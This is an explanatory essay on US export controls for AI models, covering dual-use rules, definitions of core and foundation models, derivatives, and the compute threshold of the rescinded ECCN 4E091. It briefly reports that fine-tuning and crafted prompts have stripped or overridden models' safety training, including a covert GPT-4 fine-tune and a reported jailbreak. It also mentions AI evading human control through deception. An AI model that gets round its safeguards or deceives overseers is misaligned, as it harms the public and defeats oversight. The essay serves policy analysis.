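# Defining Core AI Models and High-Risk Uses for Export Control

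## How export controls choose their targets

An export control is a legal restriction on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to another country, or on sharing technical knowledge with foreign people at home. It usually requires the exporter to apply for a licence before the sale, which a government office can grant, refuse or attach conditions to. Weapons are an obvious target, but most of the difficulty lies with dual-use items. The U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions* defines these as items that have civilian uses and also military, terrorist, law-enforcement or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses. For example, a lathe can cut parts for cars or missiles, and an AI model that finds flaws in a company's own software can also find them in someone else's.

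The AI systems at issue are mostly foundation models. *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey, 2025) describes these as neural networks that are trained on broad, unlabelled data and can perform many general tasks, from producing text and images to holding a conversation. Many companies build their products on the same few models, so the proposal is to control those "core" models and not the applications. Anyone about to send something abroad must be able to tell whether such a rule covers it. Congress wrote in its statement of export control policy, published on govinfo, that effective administration of the controls "requires a clear understanding both inside and outside the United States Government" of which items they cover.

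### The American system

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), the modern system began in 1940, when Congress allowed the President to restrict exports of military equipment, and the Export Control Act of 1949 expanded it into a comprehensive peacetime system. Congress later let the governing statute lapse, and for most of the years from 1994 to 2018 Presidents used emergency powers to maintain the dual-use controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gave those controls a permanent statutory basis.

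Under ECRA, the Commerce Department licenses dual-use exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department licenses arms exports, and the Treasury runs economic sanctions. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) compares these regimes and places most commercial AI under Commerce's. State, Defense and Energy may review any application to Commerce and have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. The departments must settle any disagreement within 90 days of the application's registration, unless one of them appeals to the President, who has no deadline. This timetable was tolerable for machinery but is slow for software that its developer may replace within months.

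ECRA's policy statement also limits BIS, allowing controls only after full consideration of their effect on the American economy and only to the extent necessary. National security controls are supposed to focus on "core technologies" and other items that someone could use to pose a serious threat to the country. Congress left the executive branch to identify those technologies.

The reach of the EAR is nonetheless very wide. In *Part 734*, which sets the regulations' scope, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims jurisdiction over nearly everything in the United States, American-origin items anywhere in the world, and certain foreign-made items. One test for a foreign-made item is the share of controlled American content in its value. The usual ceiling is 10 per cent for the most restricted destinations and 25 per cent for the rest, though for some items BIS allows no American content.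 An exporter can calculate this share for a machine with a parts list, but it is much less clear how to calculate it for an application that a foreign company has built around someone else's model.

Not every item subject to the EAR needs an export licence. BIS uses the designation EAR99 for items that are subject to the regulations but appear on no control list, and exporters can ship most of these without a licence unless the destination, buyer or intended use is a problem. Published information and software fall outside the EAR, which matters a great deal for models that developers post online.

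### The acts that can need a licence

Part 734 has a short vocabulary for the acts that BIS regulates:

- An export is the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner.
- A reexport happens when somebody abroad sends an item that falls under the EAR on to a second foreign country.
- An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country.
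- A release happens when a foreign person learns controlled technology or source code by inspecting an item, or through a spoken or written exchange.
- A deemed export is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which BIS treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

Deemed exports are the least intuitive of these, since nothing leaves the country. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* gives the rationale that working in a laboratory is an effective way to obtain sensitive technical information. American citizens, green card holders and people with protected status, such as refugees, are exempt. BIS reviewed only 1,320 deemed-export licence applications in 2019, about 4 per cent of all the applications it received, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some 44 per cent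 of them concerned Chinese nationals. A rule of this kind would immediately affect an AI laboratory with an international staff, because it would govern who could work on the model as well as who could buy it.

Under BIS rules, anyone who uses "access information", such as a password or decryption key, to cause a release of technology needs the same authorisation as someone who sends the technology directly. So a person cannot avoid the rules by leaving an encrypted file abroad and emailing the key afterwards.

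The concept of an in-country transfer fits AI less well. If a Malaysian hospital sells an imported scanner to a local weapons laboratory, the end user changes and the use probably does too, and both changes leave traces. With a general-purpose model, the same customer can switch from drafting invoices to writing malicious code from one request to the next, without transferring anything.

### Lists, uses and letters

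In a later section of the U.S. Code, Congress instructed the Secretary of Commerce to keep a list of controlled items and a separate list of foreign persons and end uses. Most American export controls are based on one of these lists.

The list of items is the Commerce Control List, and each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced computing chips, for example, come under ECCN 3A090. The 3 stands for electronics, the A for equipment and components, and the remaining digits identify the entry. Each entry also has a technical description and reasons for control, which an exporter uses together to determine which destinations need a licence. Under this list-based control, the exporter compares the product with the description and does not have to guess what the buyer is planning. Some descriptions use a numerical measure. ECCN 4A003, which covers computers, uses Adjusted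 Peak Performance, which an engineer can calculate from the hardware.

Lists are weak because officials must decide in advance which property makes an item dangerous. A seller whose product falls just below an entry's threshold needs no licence under that entry, whatever the buyer plans to do with it. Lists also don't avoid questions of purpose entirely, since part of the chip entry depends on whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. When a chip fabricator or packaging company exports certain advanced logic chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes they were designed or marketed for data centres unless the company shows otherwise.

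End-use control requires a licence because of what the recipient will do with an item, even if the item itself is ordinary. Under BIS's supercomputer rule, for example, a foreign-made item produced with specified American technology or software becomes subject to the EAR if there is "knowledge" that it will go into the development, operation or repair of a supercomputer in mainland China or Macau. The item could be a cooling part or a cable. End-user control depends instead on who the recipient is. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that need special scrutiny, and a footnote on that list marks organisations that officials have identified as Russian or Belarusian military end users. Lawyers often call both kinds catch-all controls because they reach goods that are not on any control list. They became prominent after the Cold War, when the George H. W. Bush administration focused on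 the spread of chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

A catch-all control spares officials from predicting every dangerous product, but it shifts much of the work to the exporter. Whether the control applies depends on what the exporter knows. BIS defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the control by declining to ask questions. However, a company with millions of online accounts cannot investigate its customers as closely as one with a few hundred industrial customers.

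BIS can also send a single company what practitioners call an is-informed letter, telling it that it needs a licence. Under the U.S. Code (2023), the Secretary may inform Americans "individually by specific notice" that they need a licence for activities that support missiles, nuclear explosives, or chemical or biological weapons. BIS has written similar powers into the EAR for shipments of goods. In August 2022, BIS sent such a letter to Nvidia, the American chip designer, which immediately needed a licence to send its A100 and H100 data-centre chips to China or Russia. That October, BIS published a general rule for advanced chips, with the new entry 3A090.

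The Nvidia episode shows why officials like letters, which let them act in days, name the exact product and leave the definition for later. But a letter binds only the company that receives it. A rival with an equivalent product may have no duty and no warning, and a foreign customer has no public text to check for what it can still buy. These drawbacks may be acceptable in an emergency, but letters are a poor long-term way to define a class of AI models, because other developers would have to infer the class from a letter they may never have seen.

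### From a training run to a product

American government documents now use two names for artificial intelligence. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), advised clients that the order does not change existing statutes or regulations, or which technologies federal law covers. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on a single State Department page. Outside government, "superintelligence" normally means a hypothetical system that surpasses human ability, so readers should not take "Super Intelligence" in an American rule as a capability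 threshold.

Neither "AI" nor "SI" would work as the target of an export control, because both terms are too broad. For the order's purposes, SI has the existing statutory meaning of AI, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. That definition includes spam filters. The President has asked his science adviser to propose a new definition to Congress, which may lead to a narrower one. For now, anyone drafting a control has to look at how developers make and sell a particular model.

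Developers first train a neural network by running an enormous quantity of text, images or computer code through it, having it predict missing or upcoming pieces, and adjusting its internal numbers when a prediction is wrong. According to Massey, training requires computing power, data and algorithms. A government could intervene at this stage by restricting any of the three, and the chips that supply the computing power are the easiest to restrict.

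Training produces a set of weights, the final values of the numbers it adjusts. The weights are stored in files, and together with the architecture (the plan of how the numbers connect) they are enough to run the model. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can use the model without the developer's help or knowledge, which makes the transfer of those files an obvious candidate for control.

Few customers want a model exactly as its original training leaves it, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more selective body of material. Anyone else who has the weights can do the same. Fine-tuning can turn a general model into a legal assistant or a chemistry tutor, but it can also weaken the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. It usually takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power. Regulators therefore have to decide whether a control on a model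 still applies after the model is altered. When BIS drafted a rule for model weights under ECCN 4E091, it included fine-tuned and compressed versions.

With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests over the internet. A user in another country may get most of the model's practical value without a copy crossing a border. A control would most naturally apply to the account, based on who opened it, from where, and what the provider knows about the user's work. Finally, a software company may put a model inside an application, such as a coding tool or a system for reading satellite photographs, either by calling the hosted version or by including a copy of the weights. A rule could apply to the finished application, but its maker may know little about how another firm trained the model, and the eventual buyer may not know which model it uses.

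### The comparison with a chip

In AI, American officials have the most experience controlling exports of chips, and Cremean notes that the controls have fallen mainly on hardware. Chips suit export controls because their makers can measure their performance before the first sale, and that performance stays much the same afterwards. The factory produces a known number of chips, and the seller ships each one to an address with an invoice and keeps no copy.

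Export controls are harder to enforce on AI models than on physical goods. A developer may discover an important ability only after training is over, and a customer can add abilities by fine-tuning. Copying the weights costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. If the developer hosts the model, people abroad can use it without any shipment. If the developer gives the model away, there may be no sale either. Massey points out that open-source software requires no transaction, so it falls outside investment and trade rules that apply to transactions.

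Cremean goes further and argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that agencies have mostly declined to impose them for this reason. The first claim is fairly convincing for models that anyone can download, but less so for a model that one company keeps on guarded servers, because the company can refuse a customer or close an account. Cremean also thinks chip controls bring limited benefits even when officials run them efficiently, partly because foreign manufacturers respond by developing their own chips. A precise definition makes a control easier to obey and enforce, but the control can still fail to keep the capability from a rival. Chips also become a less clear-cut target once they are running, because a customer on another continent can rent time on them over the internet, and the shipping address shows only where the machine is.

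## What makes a model a core model

In late 2024 Angela Luna, a technology analyst at the Washington think tank American Action Forum, suggested in *AI Export Controls: Balancing National Security and AI Innovation* that American lawmakers restrict access only to core models, and perhaps to specific uses that pose genuine threats to national security. Companies could keep exporting commercial applications and embedded uses of AI that carry minimal risk. Luna worried that a bill then before Congress would otherwise catch ordinary products, such as the face-recognition software that airports, shops and banks use.

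Luna describes core models only as "models that serve as the fundamental building blocks for various AI applications". She gives no minimum number of applications, size threshold or test of ability. She leaves open whether a modified copy of a core model is still a core model, and whether restricting "access" means only keeping the weights in the country or also denying foreign customers use of the model over the internet. At one point she suggests blocking the underlying models while letting companies sell applications overseas, which assumes that an exporter can tell the two apart. The Forum's later paper on the subject, *Beyond Chips* (2026), covers controls on chips, cloud computing and two named Anthropic models but does not use the term.

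### The nearest definitions

Lawmakers could borrow from three existing definitions. The Stanford paper *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) coined the term "foundation model". It rejected "general-purpose model" because that term failed to convey that such a model is unfinished until someone adapts it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) narrowed the Stanford term to "dual-use foundation model" and required developers of these models to report on their training, security and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates the "general-purpose AI model".

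| | Core model | Foundation model | Dual-use foundation model | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No condition | "broad data" | "broad data" | "a large amount of data", as a typical case |
| Training method | No condition | Generally self-supervision | Generally self-supervision | Self-supervision, as a typical case |
| Size | No condition | No condition | "at least tens of billions of parameters" | No condition in the definition itself |
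| Range | Building block for "various AI applications" | Adaptable to "a wide range of downstream tasks" | Applicable across "a wide range of contexts" | Competent at "a wide range of distinct tasks" |
| Danger | No condition | No condition | Strong performance at tasks that pose "a serious risk" | No condition, but a separate class for "systemic risk" |

Breadth is the hardest of these properties to define. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) tries to define broad training data as data on many economically or strategically useful tasks, which would include a large collection of web pages but not a set of weather records. The paper says the idea may still be too vague for a regulation, although judges often handle vague concepts, and it finds none of the alternatives fully satisfying. Breadth is also a poor measure of danger. Nobody is proposing to license exports of BERT,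 a language model that Google was using in its search engine by 2021, even though it is one of the Stanford group's own examples of a foundation model.

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a technical survey, lists self-supervision, or training by prediction, as one of three features that set foundation models apart. That works as a description, but a law that required self-supervision would miss an equally capable model trained another way. All three definitions mention self-supervision only as the usual case, which avoids this problem.

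Executive Order 14110 is the only one of the three that sets a minimum size, measured in parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a model. A developer can count them exactly. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would meet the minimum, but its predecessor GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, would not. The minimum becomes less useful over time because developers keep making smaller models more capable.

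The European definition depends on what a model can already do, whereas the Stanford one also covers what people could adapt it to do. The European Commission acknowledges in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that nobody can list all the tasks a general-purpose model must perform, so it looks at training compute and at whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text. It allows exceptions both for models that meet these criteria and for models that don't. The Act also exempts models used only for research or prototyping before a commercial release. This exemption would be unsafe in an export control, because a laboratory's most capable model may be unreleased, and the model's weights can leave the country without a sale.

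Only the American order made danger part of its definition. It covered a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose serious risks. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Because the order included models that could be "easily modified", developers also had to consider what others could easily turn a model into. European legislators instead created a class of general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the technology improves.

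A model met the American definition even if users received it with technical protections against misuse, and the Commission does not accept such protections as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk class. The same approach makes sense for exports, because a recipient of the weights may be able to remove the protections. The order's definition is the closest of the three to what Luna seems to want, since it combines a wide range of uses with a serious threat, but an exporter would still need an agreed test for the threat.

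### Derivatives, specialists, systems and products

An exporter also has to distinguish a core model from what people build with it, and from models that are dangerous but not general. Under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Executive Order 14110 also defined models and systems separately, but its definition of "AI system" covered any software, hardware or tool that operates even partly using AI, including a car with a voice assistant.

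There are very many fine-tuned derivatives, whose weights differ from the core model's. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) notes that the model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of which seemed to be modified versions of earlier ones. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 client organisations to 18,000 during 2023.

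A specialist model does one kind of work, such as forecasting the weather or transcribing speech. The Commission excludes such models from the general-purpose class if they can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, however much computing power was used to train them. Narrow models can still be dangerous. Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and set a much lower compute threshold for them than for other models. Many of these models would probably not have fit the order's own definition, which required broad training data and use in a wide range of contexts. A rule for core models would probably miss them too, so a government worried about biological weapons would need a separate control for them.

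Developers can also add software around a model without changing its weights. This software, called scaffolding, can for example let the model search the web, run programs or choose between several attempts at an answer. The resulting system may complete tasks that the model alone could not.

Finally, a company can embed a model in a product such as a phone app. Luna's exemption for embedded uses would have to treat an app that calls a hosted model differently from one that carries the weights, since a skilled buyer may be able to extract weights stored on the phone. European rules still cover embedded models. The Commission considers a model to be on the European market once a system containing it goes on sale there, even if the developer supplied the model to a product maker elsewhere. If the developer has clearly excluded Europe, the product maker is responsible instead.

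In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both products use the same underlying model. As Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains, Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5. According to Nachez, in *Same model, different safeguards*, Anthropic applies the safeguards as a layer when the model runs, separate from the weights. The two products therefore share one core model, and a thief who copied its weights would get the model without the safeguards.

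### When a derivative becomes a new core model

The Commission gives the most detailed answer to this question. It treats everything the original developer does after the main training run starts, including compression, as work on the same model. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough indicator of significance is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below that threshold.

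The European one-third threshold is reasonable for deciding who must write the documentation, which is much of its purpose, but it is far too high for an export control. Williams and colleagues report that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 per cent of the original training, and that developers can cheaply undo a model's safety training while keeping most of its abilities. In one experiment they describe, researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface so that it would act on harmful instructions. Another team found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets could accidentally weaken a model's safety training. If cost is a fair guide to compute, someone could make a derivative more dangerous than its parent with about a thirtieth of the compute needed to reach the threshold.

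A simpler export rule would be inheritance, under which a derivative of a controlled model stays controlled unless its maker can show that the dangerous ability is gone. BIS took a step in this direction with its draft rule for model weights. But inheritance would affect many people. For example, a hospital that fine-tuned a controlled model to summarise patient notes would need a licence to share it with a partner abroad. There is also little evidence so far that derivatives do harm. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases, though they point out that it is hard to trace a particular harm to a particular modification.

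A model derived from an uncontrolled one has no core status to inherit. It should count as a new core model once it has the range and the dangerous abilities that would bring any other model under control, regardless of how much compute the modification took. But its maker would have to notice that it qualifies, and a small company may not have the necessary test or any reason to run it.

### The case for control at the core

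The argument for controlling core models rather than applications has three premises: the dangerous ability lies in the core model, an application does not transfer that ability, and there are few core models. Massey also recommends federal regulation of foundation models themselves.

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford observed that developers were adapting nearly all leading language systems from a few foundation models, so every system would inherit the defects of the model it was built on. Systems presumably inherit dangerous knowledge too, which gives some support to the claim that the ability lies in the core model. But developers can add some abilities after the main training, through better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and colleagues, who found that most such improvements raised test performance more than a fivefold increase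 in training compute would have, and many raised it more than a twentyfold increase would have. A core model that looks safe in testing could therefore become dangerous once a customer makes these improvements.

Defenders of upstream control can reply that these additions take little work only because the core model's developer has already done the hard part. Someone who has the model can add the tools in weeks, but the tools are of little use without a capable model. I think an export control works best on the component that an adversary cannot easily replace.

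The reply is persuasive for general models, but it does not cover a specialist biological model trained from scratch. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues also found it easier to reason about the effects of a specific system with specific users than about those of a foundation model that people might adapt in unforeseen ways. A licensing officer who looks only at the core model would face that difficulty with every application.

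Whether an application gives users access to the model's dangerous ability depends on its design. A program that only reads invoices may give its user no practical way to ask the model about software flaws. A general chatbot is also a commercial application, but it gives the user most of the model's abilities. Safeguards limit this access, but Williams and colleagues note that people have used carefully written prompts to override the safety controls of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so officials evidently did not regard Fable 5 as a harmless application of a dangerous model. The American Action Forum attributes the decision to the models' cyber capabilities and a reported jailbreak (a way around the safeguards).

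A company that hosts a model can still repair its safeguards and cut off abusers, which is the best argument for exempting commercial applications. This justifies lighter treatment for a narrow product on the developer's own servers, but not an exemption for every commercial application. Any exemption would have to depend on what a buyer can actually get out of the product.

The number of core models depends almost entirely on the definition. The European Commission has described models with systemic risk as the work of "a handful of companies", which a licensing office could manage. For the wider general-purpose class, The Stack reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the Commission's compute mark and another 126 that might be above it. Luna's building-block phrase would presumably cover most of those, as well as some of the derivatives on Hugging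 Face. Defenders can reduce the number by controlling only the most capable or dangerous models. But then the models are selected for the danger they pose, and their use in many applications only explains why controlling them might be efficient.

Williams and colleagues, writing about European and British regulation, expect rules for upstream developers to be necessary. They also doubt these developers can foresee every modification, and would consider direct rules for downstream developers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. For exports, this suggests starting with the core model and keeping some control over dangerous derivatives and uses.

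### What a regulator could measure

Any of these definitions needs a measurement behind it. At the request of California's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, examined how a government could decide which models deserve closer scrutiny. They had duties such as disclosure and testing in mind, but their four approaches apply equally well to exports:

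- **The developer**, for example its number of employees. The group advises against this, because a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build a hugely influential model, while a large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.
- **The cost of development**, usually training compute. A developer can estimate this before training begins, but it is a weak guide to risk. The group would use it at most as a first filter.
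- **The model itself**, for example its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. This fits the aim of preventing misuse, but the results come only after training and experts have not settled which tests to trust.
- **Its impact**, for example the number of commercial users. This identifies models that many people depend on, but the figure is available only after release, and the developer of an open-weight model may never know it.

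Read literally, Luna's definition belongs under impact, since a model becomes a building block when other people build on it. European legislators use a similar measure, whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users, as one possible sign of systemic risk. This information comes too late for an export control, because nobody can count a model's applications until it is in use, quite possibly abroad. A government that wants to keep a dangerous ability from an adversary would do better to measure that ability directly before release, with compute as an easy way to choose which models to test.

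Outsiders also need to be able to check whether a model qualifies. *The California Report* cites an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether they were covered, and very few concluded that they were. American exporters normally classify their own products, so BIS would face the same problem. An outside tester with access to a model can repeat an evaluation, and data-centre operators may be able to confirm a compute figure. Outsiders often cannot see training data, which makes "broad data" a poor condition for a licence even though it appears in two of the three established definitions.

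## Defining the controlled model by training compute

The United States defined controlled models by training compute when it first put the weights of general AI models on its export control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models (those whose developers do not publish the weights). BIS never enforced the entry and has since deleted it. It is still the most detailed public definition of a controlled model that American officials have written, and its notes show the strengths and limits of compute as a criterion.

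### What the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. BIS defined parameters as any values that a model learns during training, so the entry left out the architecture and the supporting code. BIS reasoned that a rival can often find the architecture and code in public documents or reverse-engineer them, whereas producing the parameters takes thousands of advanced chips and several months.

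An exporter would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country. Under the licensing policy in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, AGORA's archived copy of the regulation, BIS would presume denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 listed partners. The partners included Germany, Japan and Taiwan, but not Poland, India or Singapore. BIS was this strict because weights are so easy to copy that a single leak would be permanent.

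Companies based in the listed places had much easier terms. They could receive the weights without an individual licence and store them in a third country, other than Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. In return, they had to meet detailed security conditions, such as keeping the weights on devices that no other organisation used and limiting how fast data could leave through any interface that gave access to the weights. The rule also exempted these companies' permanent employees from the deemed-export requirement, so a Chinese citizen with a permanent job at a Californian laboratory could have worked on a controlled model without a licence under this entry.

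BIS also claimed jurisdiction over some models that foreign companies trained abroad. It used a foreign direct product rule, which, like its supercomputer rule, covers foreign-made items because American technology was used to make them. BIS treated the data centre as a factory and its chips as major components. If the chips were subject to the EAR and on the control list, any weights above the threshold were subject to the EAR too. A French laboratory that trained such a model on Nvidia chips in Norway would have had to consider American law before sending the weights to a company in Brazil.

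Later changes to a foreign-made model did not free it from the rule, even if the developer made them on uncontrolled hardware. BIS gave the examples of fine-tuning and quantisation, which compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. The rule would not have applied to a developer that used only chips outside American jurisdiction. But BIS thought nobody could train at this scale without advanced chips, and it had found many foreign developers using chips made with American technology.

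### Counting the operations

An operation here is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication or one addition. BIS counted the operations in the main training run and in any later training, but not the work of collecting and selecting the data. Its technical notes derive the usual estimate from a very simple network with N parameters. When a piece of training data passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes:

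Compute = 6 × N × D

For a language model, D is the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is just below the threshold, so the weights need no licence under this entry. Training on 5 per cent more tokens, or 42 trillion, is unlikely to make a safe model dangerous, but it raises the total to 1.008 × 10^26, and the weights then need a licence for every country.

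Any numerical threshold produces cases like this, and chip exporters have dealt with them for years. But an AI developer has unusual freedom to choose which side of the threshold its model falls on. If the developer in the example cut the model to 380 billion parameters and still used 42 trillion tokens, the total would fall to about 9.58 × 10^25. It could also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are used for each token, so N is roughly the number of active parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters but only 40 billion active ones would need about a tenth of the compute for the same 40 trillion tokens.

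BIS added later training to the original total, so a fine-tuned version of a controlled model could never drop below the threshold. This counting rule alone was enough to implement the inheritance approach to derivatives. It also meant that a customer could create a controlled item by accident. Fine-tuning the 9.6 × 10^25 model with another 4 × 10^24 operations, for example, would bring the total to 10^26. To avoid this, the customer would need to know how much compute the original developer had used, which developers often keep secret.

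Under a separate BIS rule, approved data centres outside the listed countries could fine-tune a controlled model only if the fine-tuning took no more than 25 per cent of the original training operations. This limit is close to the European Commission's one-third threshold for a significant modification, and it is too high for the same reason.

The most complicated counting rule covers synthetic data, which is training material that another model has generated. Without such a rule, a company could train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique known as distillation, and then declare only the small model's compute. BIS therefore required developers to add the operations that generated the data if more than 10 per cent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model. If that model's weights were also unpublished, developers had to add its training operations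 as well.

Suppose a company trains a small model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, all of them written by a closed model with 400 billion parameters that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. Training the small model takes only 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Generating the tokens, which needs only the forward pass, adds roughly 8 × 10^24. Including the large model's training brings the total to about 1.29 × 10^26, so the small model needs a licence. If the large model had supplied only 9 per cent of the data and the rest had come from published sources, the company would have counted only 1.2 × 10^24 operations and needed no licence.

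The notes fit newer training methods less well. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that score well. Making the attempts can take more compute than learning from them. BIS treated earlier versions of a model as the same data-generating model, so the attempts would probably count once they made up more than a tenth of the training. But the notes do not mention reinforcement learning, so two careful developers could reach different totals for the same model.

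### Open-weight models and the moving threshold

BIS did not control published weights. In January 2025 it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted models derived from published ones, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of a baseline, whichever was higher. However, BIS gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25 in its explanation of the rule. It also defined the baseline by pointing to "Note 2", although the entry has two notes with that number, one defining operations and the other dealing with how capable published models are.

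BIS did not want to burden companies whose closed models were weaker than something anyone could download. So it also exempted any model that took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model, using the most efficient published methods. BIS would judge how good the published model was from a combination of widely used benchmarks. In effect, the threshold was the higher of two numbers:

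Threshold = the larger of 10^26 and C

C is the compute needed to match the best open-weight model. If matching it took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence. Exporters could classify their own models using official guidance, or ask BIS for a ruling. The US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy would provide technical opinions.

BIS intended this exemption to free closed-weight models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, but the test compares training compute. BIS noted that closed-weight developers had private methods that got more capability from the same compute. A developer with good enough methods could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations that was better than the best open-weight model and still qualify for the exemption. A less efficient developer could use 4 × 10^26 operations on a worse model and need a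 licence. Comparing benchmark scores directly would have avoided both errors, though it would have made the control depend on the benchmarks.

The exemption could also raise the threshold but not lower it. To give exporters certainty, BIS stated that C should not fall as algorithms improved, and it did not provide for lowering 10^26 either. Meanwhile, the compute needed for any particular dangerous ability would tend to fall.

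Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the control. If the aim is to protect the American lead, the threshold should rise as other countries catch up, because restricting an ability that everyone has achieves nothing. If the aim is to stop terrorists from getting help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as models that can provide that help take less compute to train. BIS gave both reasons for the rule. It dealt with the conflict by concentrating on the frontier, since it expected foreign sources to keep supplying less advanced models.

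### Why BIS chose compute

The Bureau of Industry and Security called compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It relied on research showing that performance depends largely on the number of parameters and the amounts of training data and compute. It also relied on general agreement that more compute improves performance if the architecture stays the same. The Bureau said better measures might appear and that it would consider them.

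BIS chose 10^26 partly for practical reasons. Companies had already stored less compute-intensive models around the world, and foreign developers offered similar ones, so a lower threshold would have been ineffective. Government experts also agreed that the next generation of models, at around 10^26, would make it significantly easier to carry out activities that threaten national security. This was a forecast, since most of those models did not exist yet, and BIS did not publish a test showing that a particular ability appears at that scale.

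Compute has several advantages for a licensing office. One is that developers set a compute budget before training starts, so they can plan data centres and partnerships around a possible licence.

Outsiders can also roughly check training compute. Suppose each chip in a data centre sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At that rate, 30,000 chips would take about 97 days to reach 10^26 operations. The data centre's operator would know the number of chips and the dates, even if it knew nothing about the model. BIS made some use of this by warning cloud companies about customers with parent companies outside the listed countries. A cloud company that helped such a customer train a model above the threshold was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights.

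A high threshold also affects few companies. BIS expected the whole rule, including its much larger chip provisions, to add about 800 submissions. A startup fine-tuning a small model would not have needed to hire an export lawyer, but this would be harder to guarantee under a rule based on dangerous uses.

### The European thresholds

The EU's AI Act also uses training compute, but with much milder consequences. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, which place it in the Act's systemic-risk class. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not belong in the class, and the Commission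 can add a model trained with less compute.

| Rule | Training compute | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines | More than 10^23 | One of the signs that a model is general-purpose, which brings documentation duties |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26 | Duty to report to the US government |
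| ECCN 4E091 (rescinded) | 10^26 or more | Licence requirement for exporting closed weights, with denial presumed for most countries |

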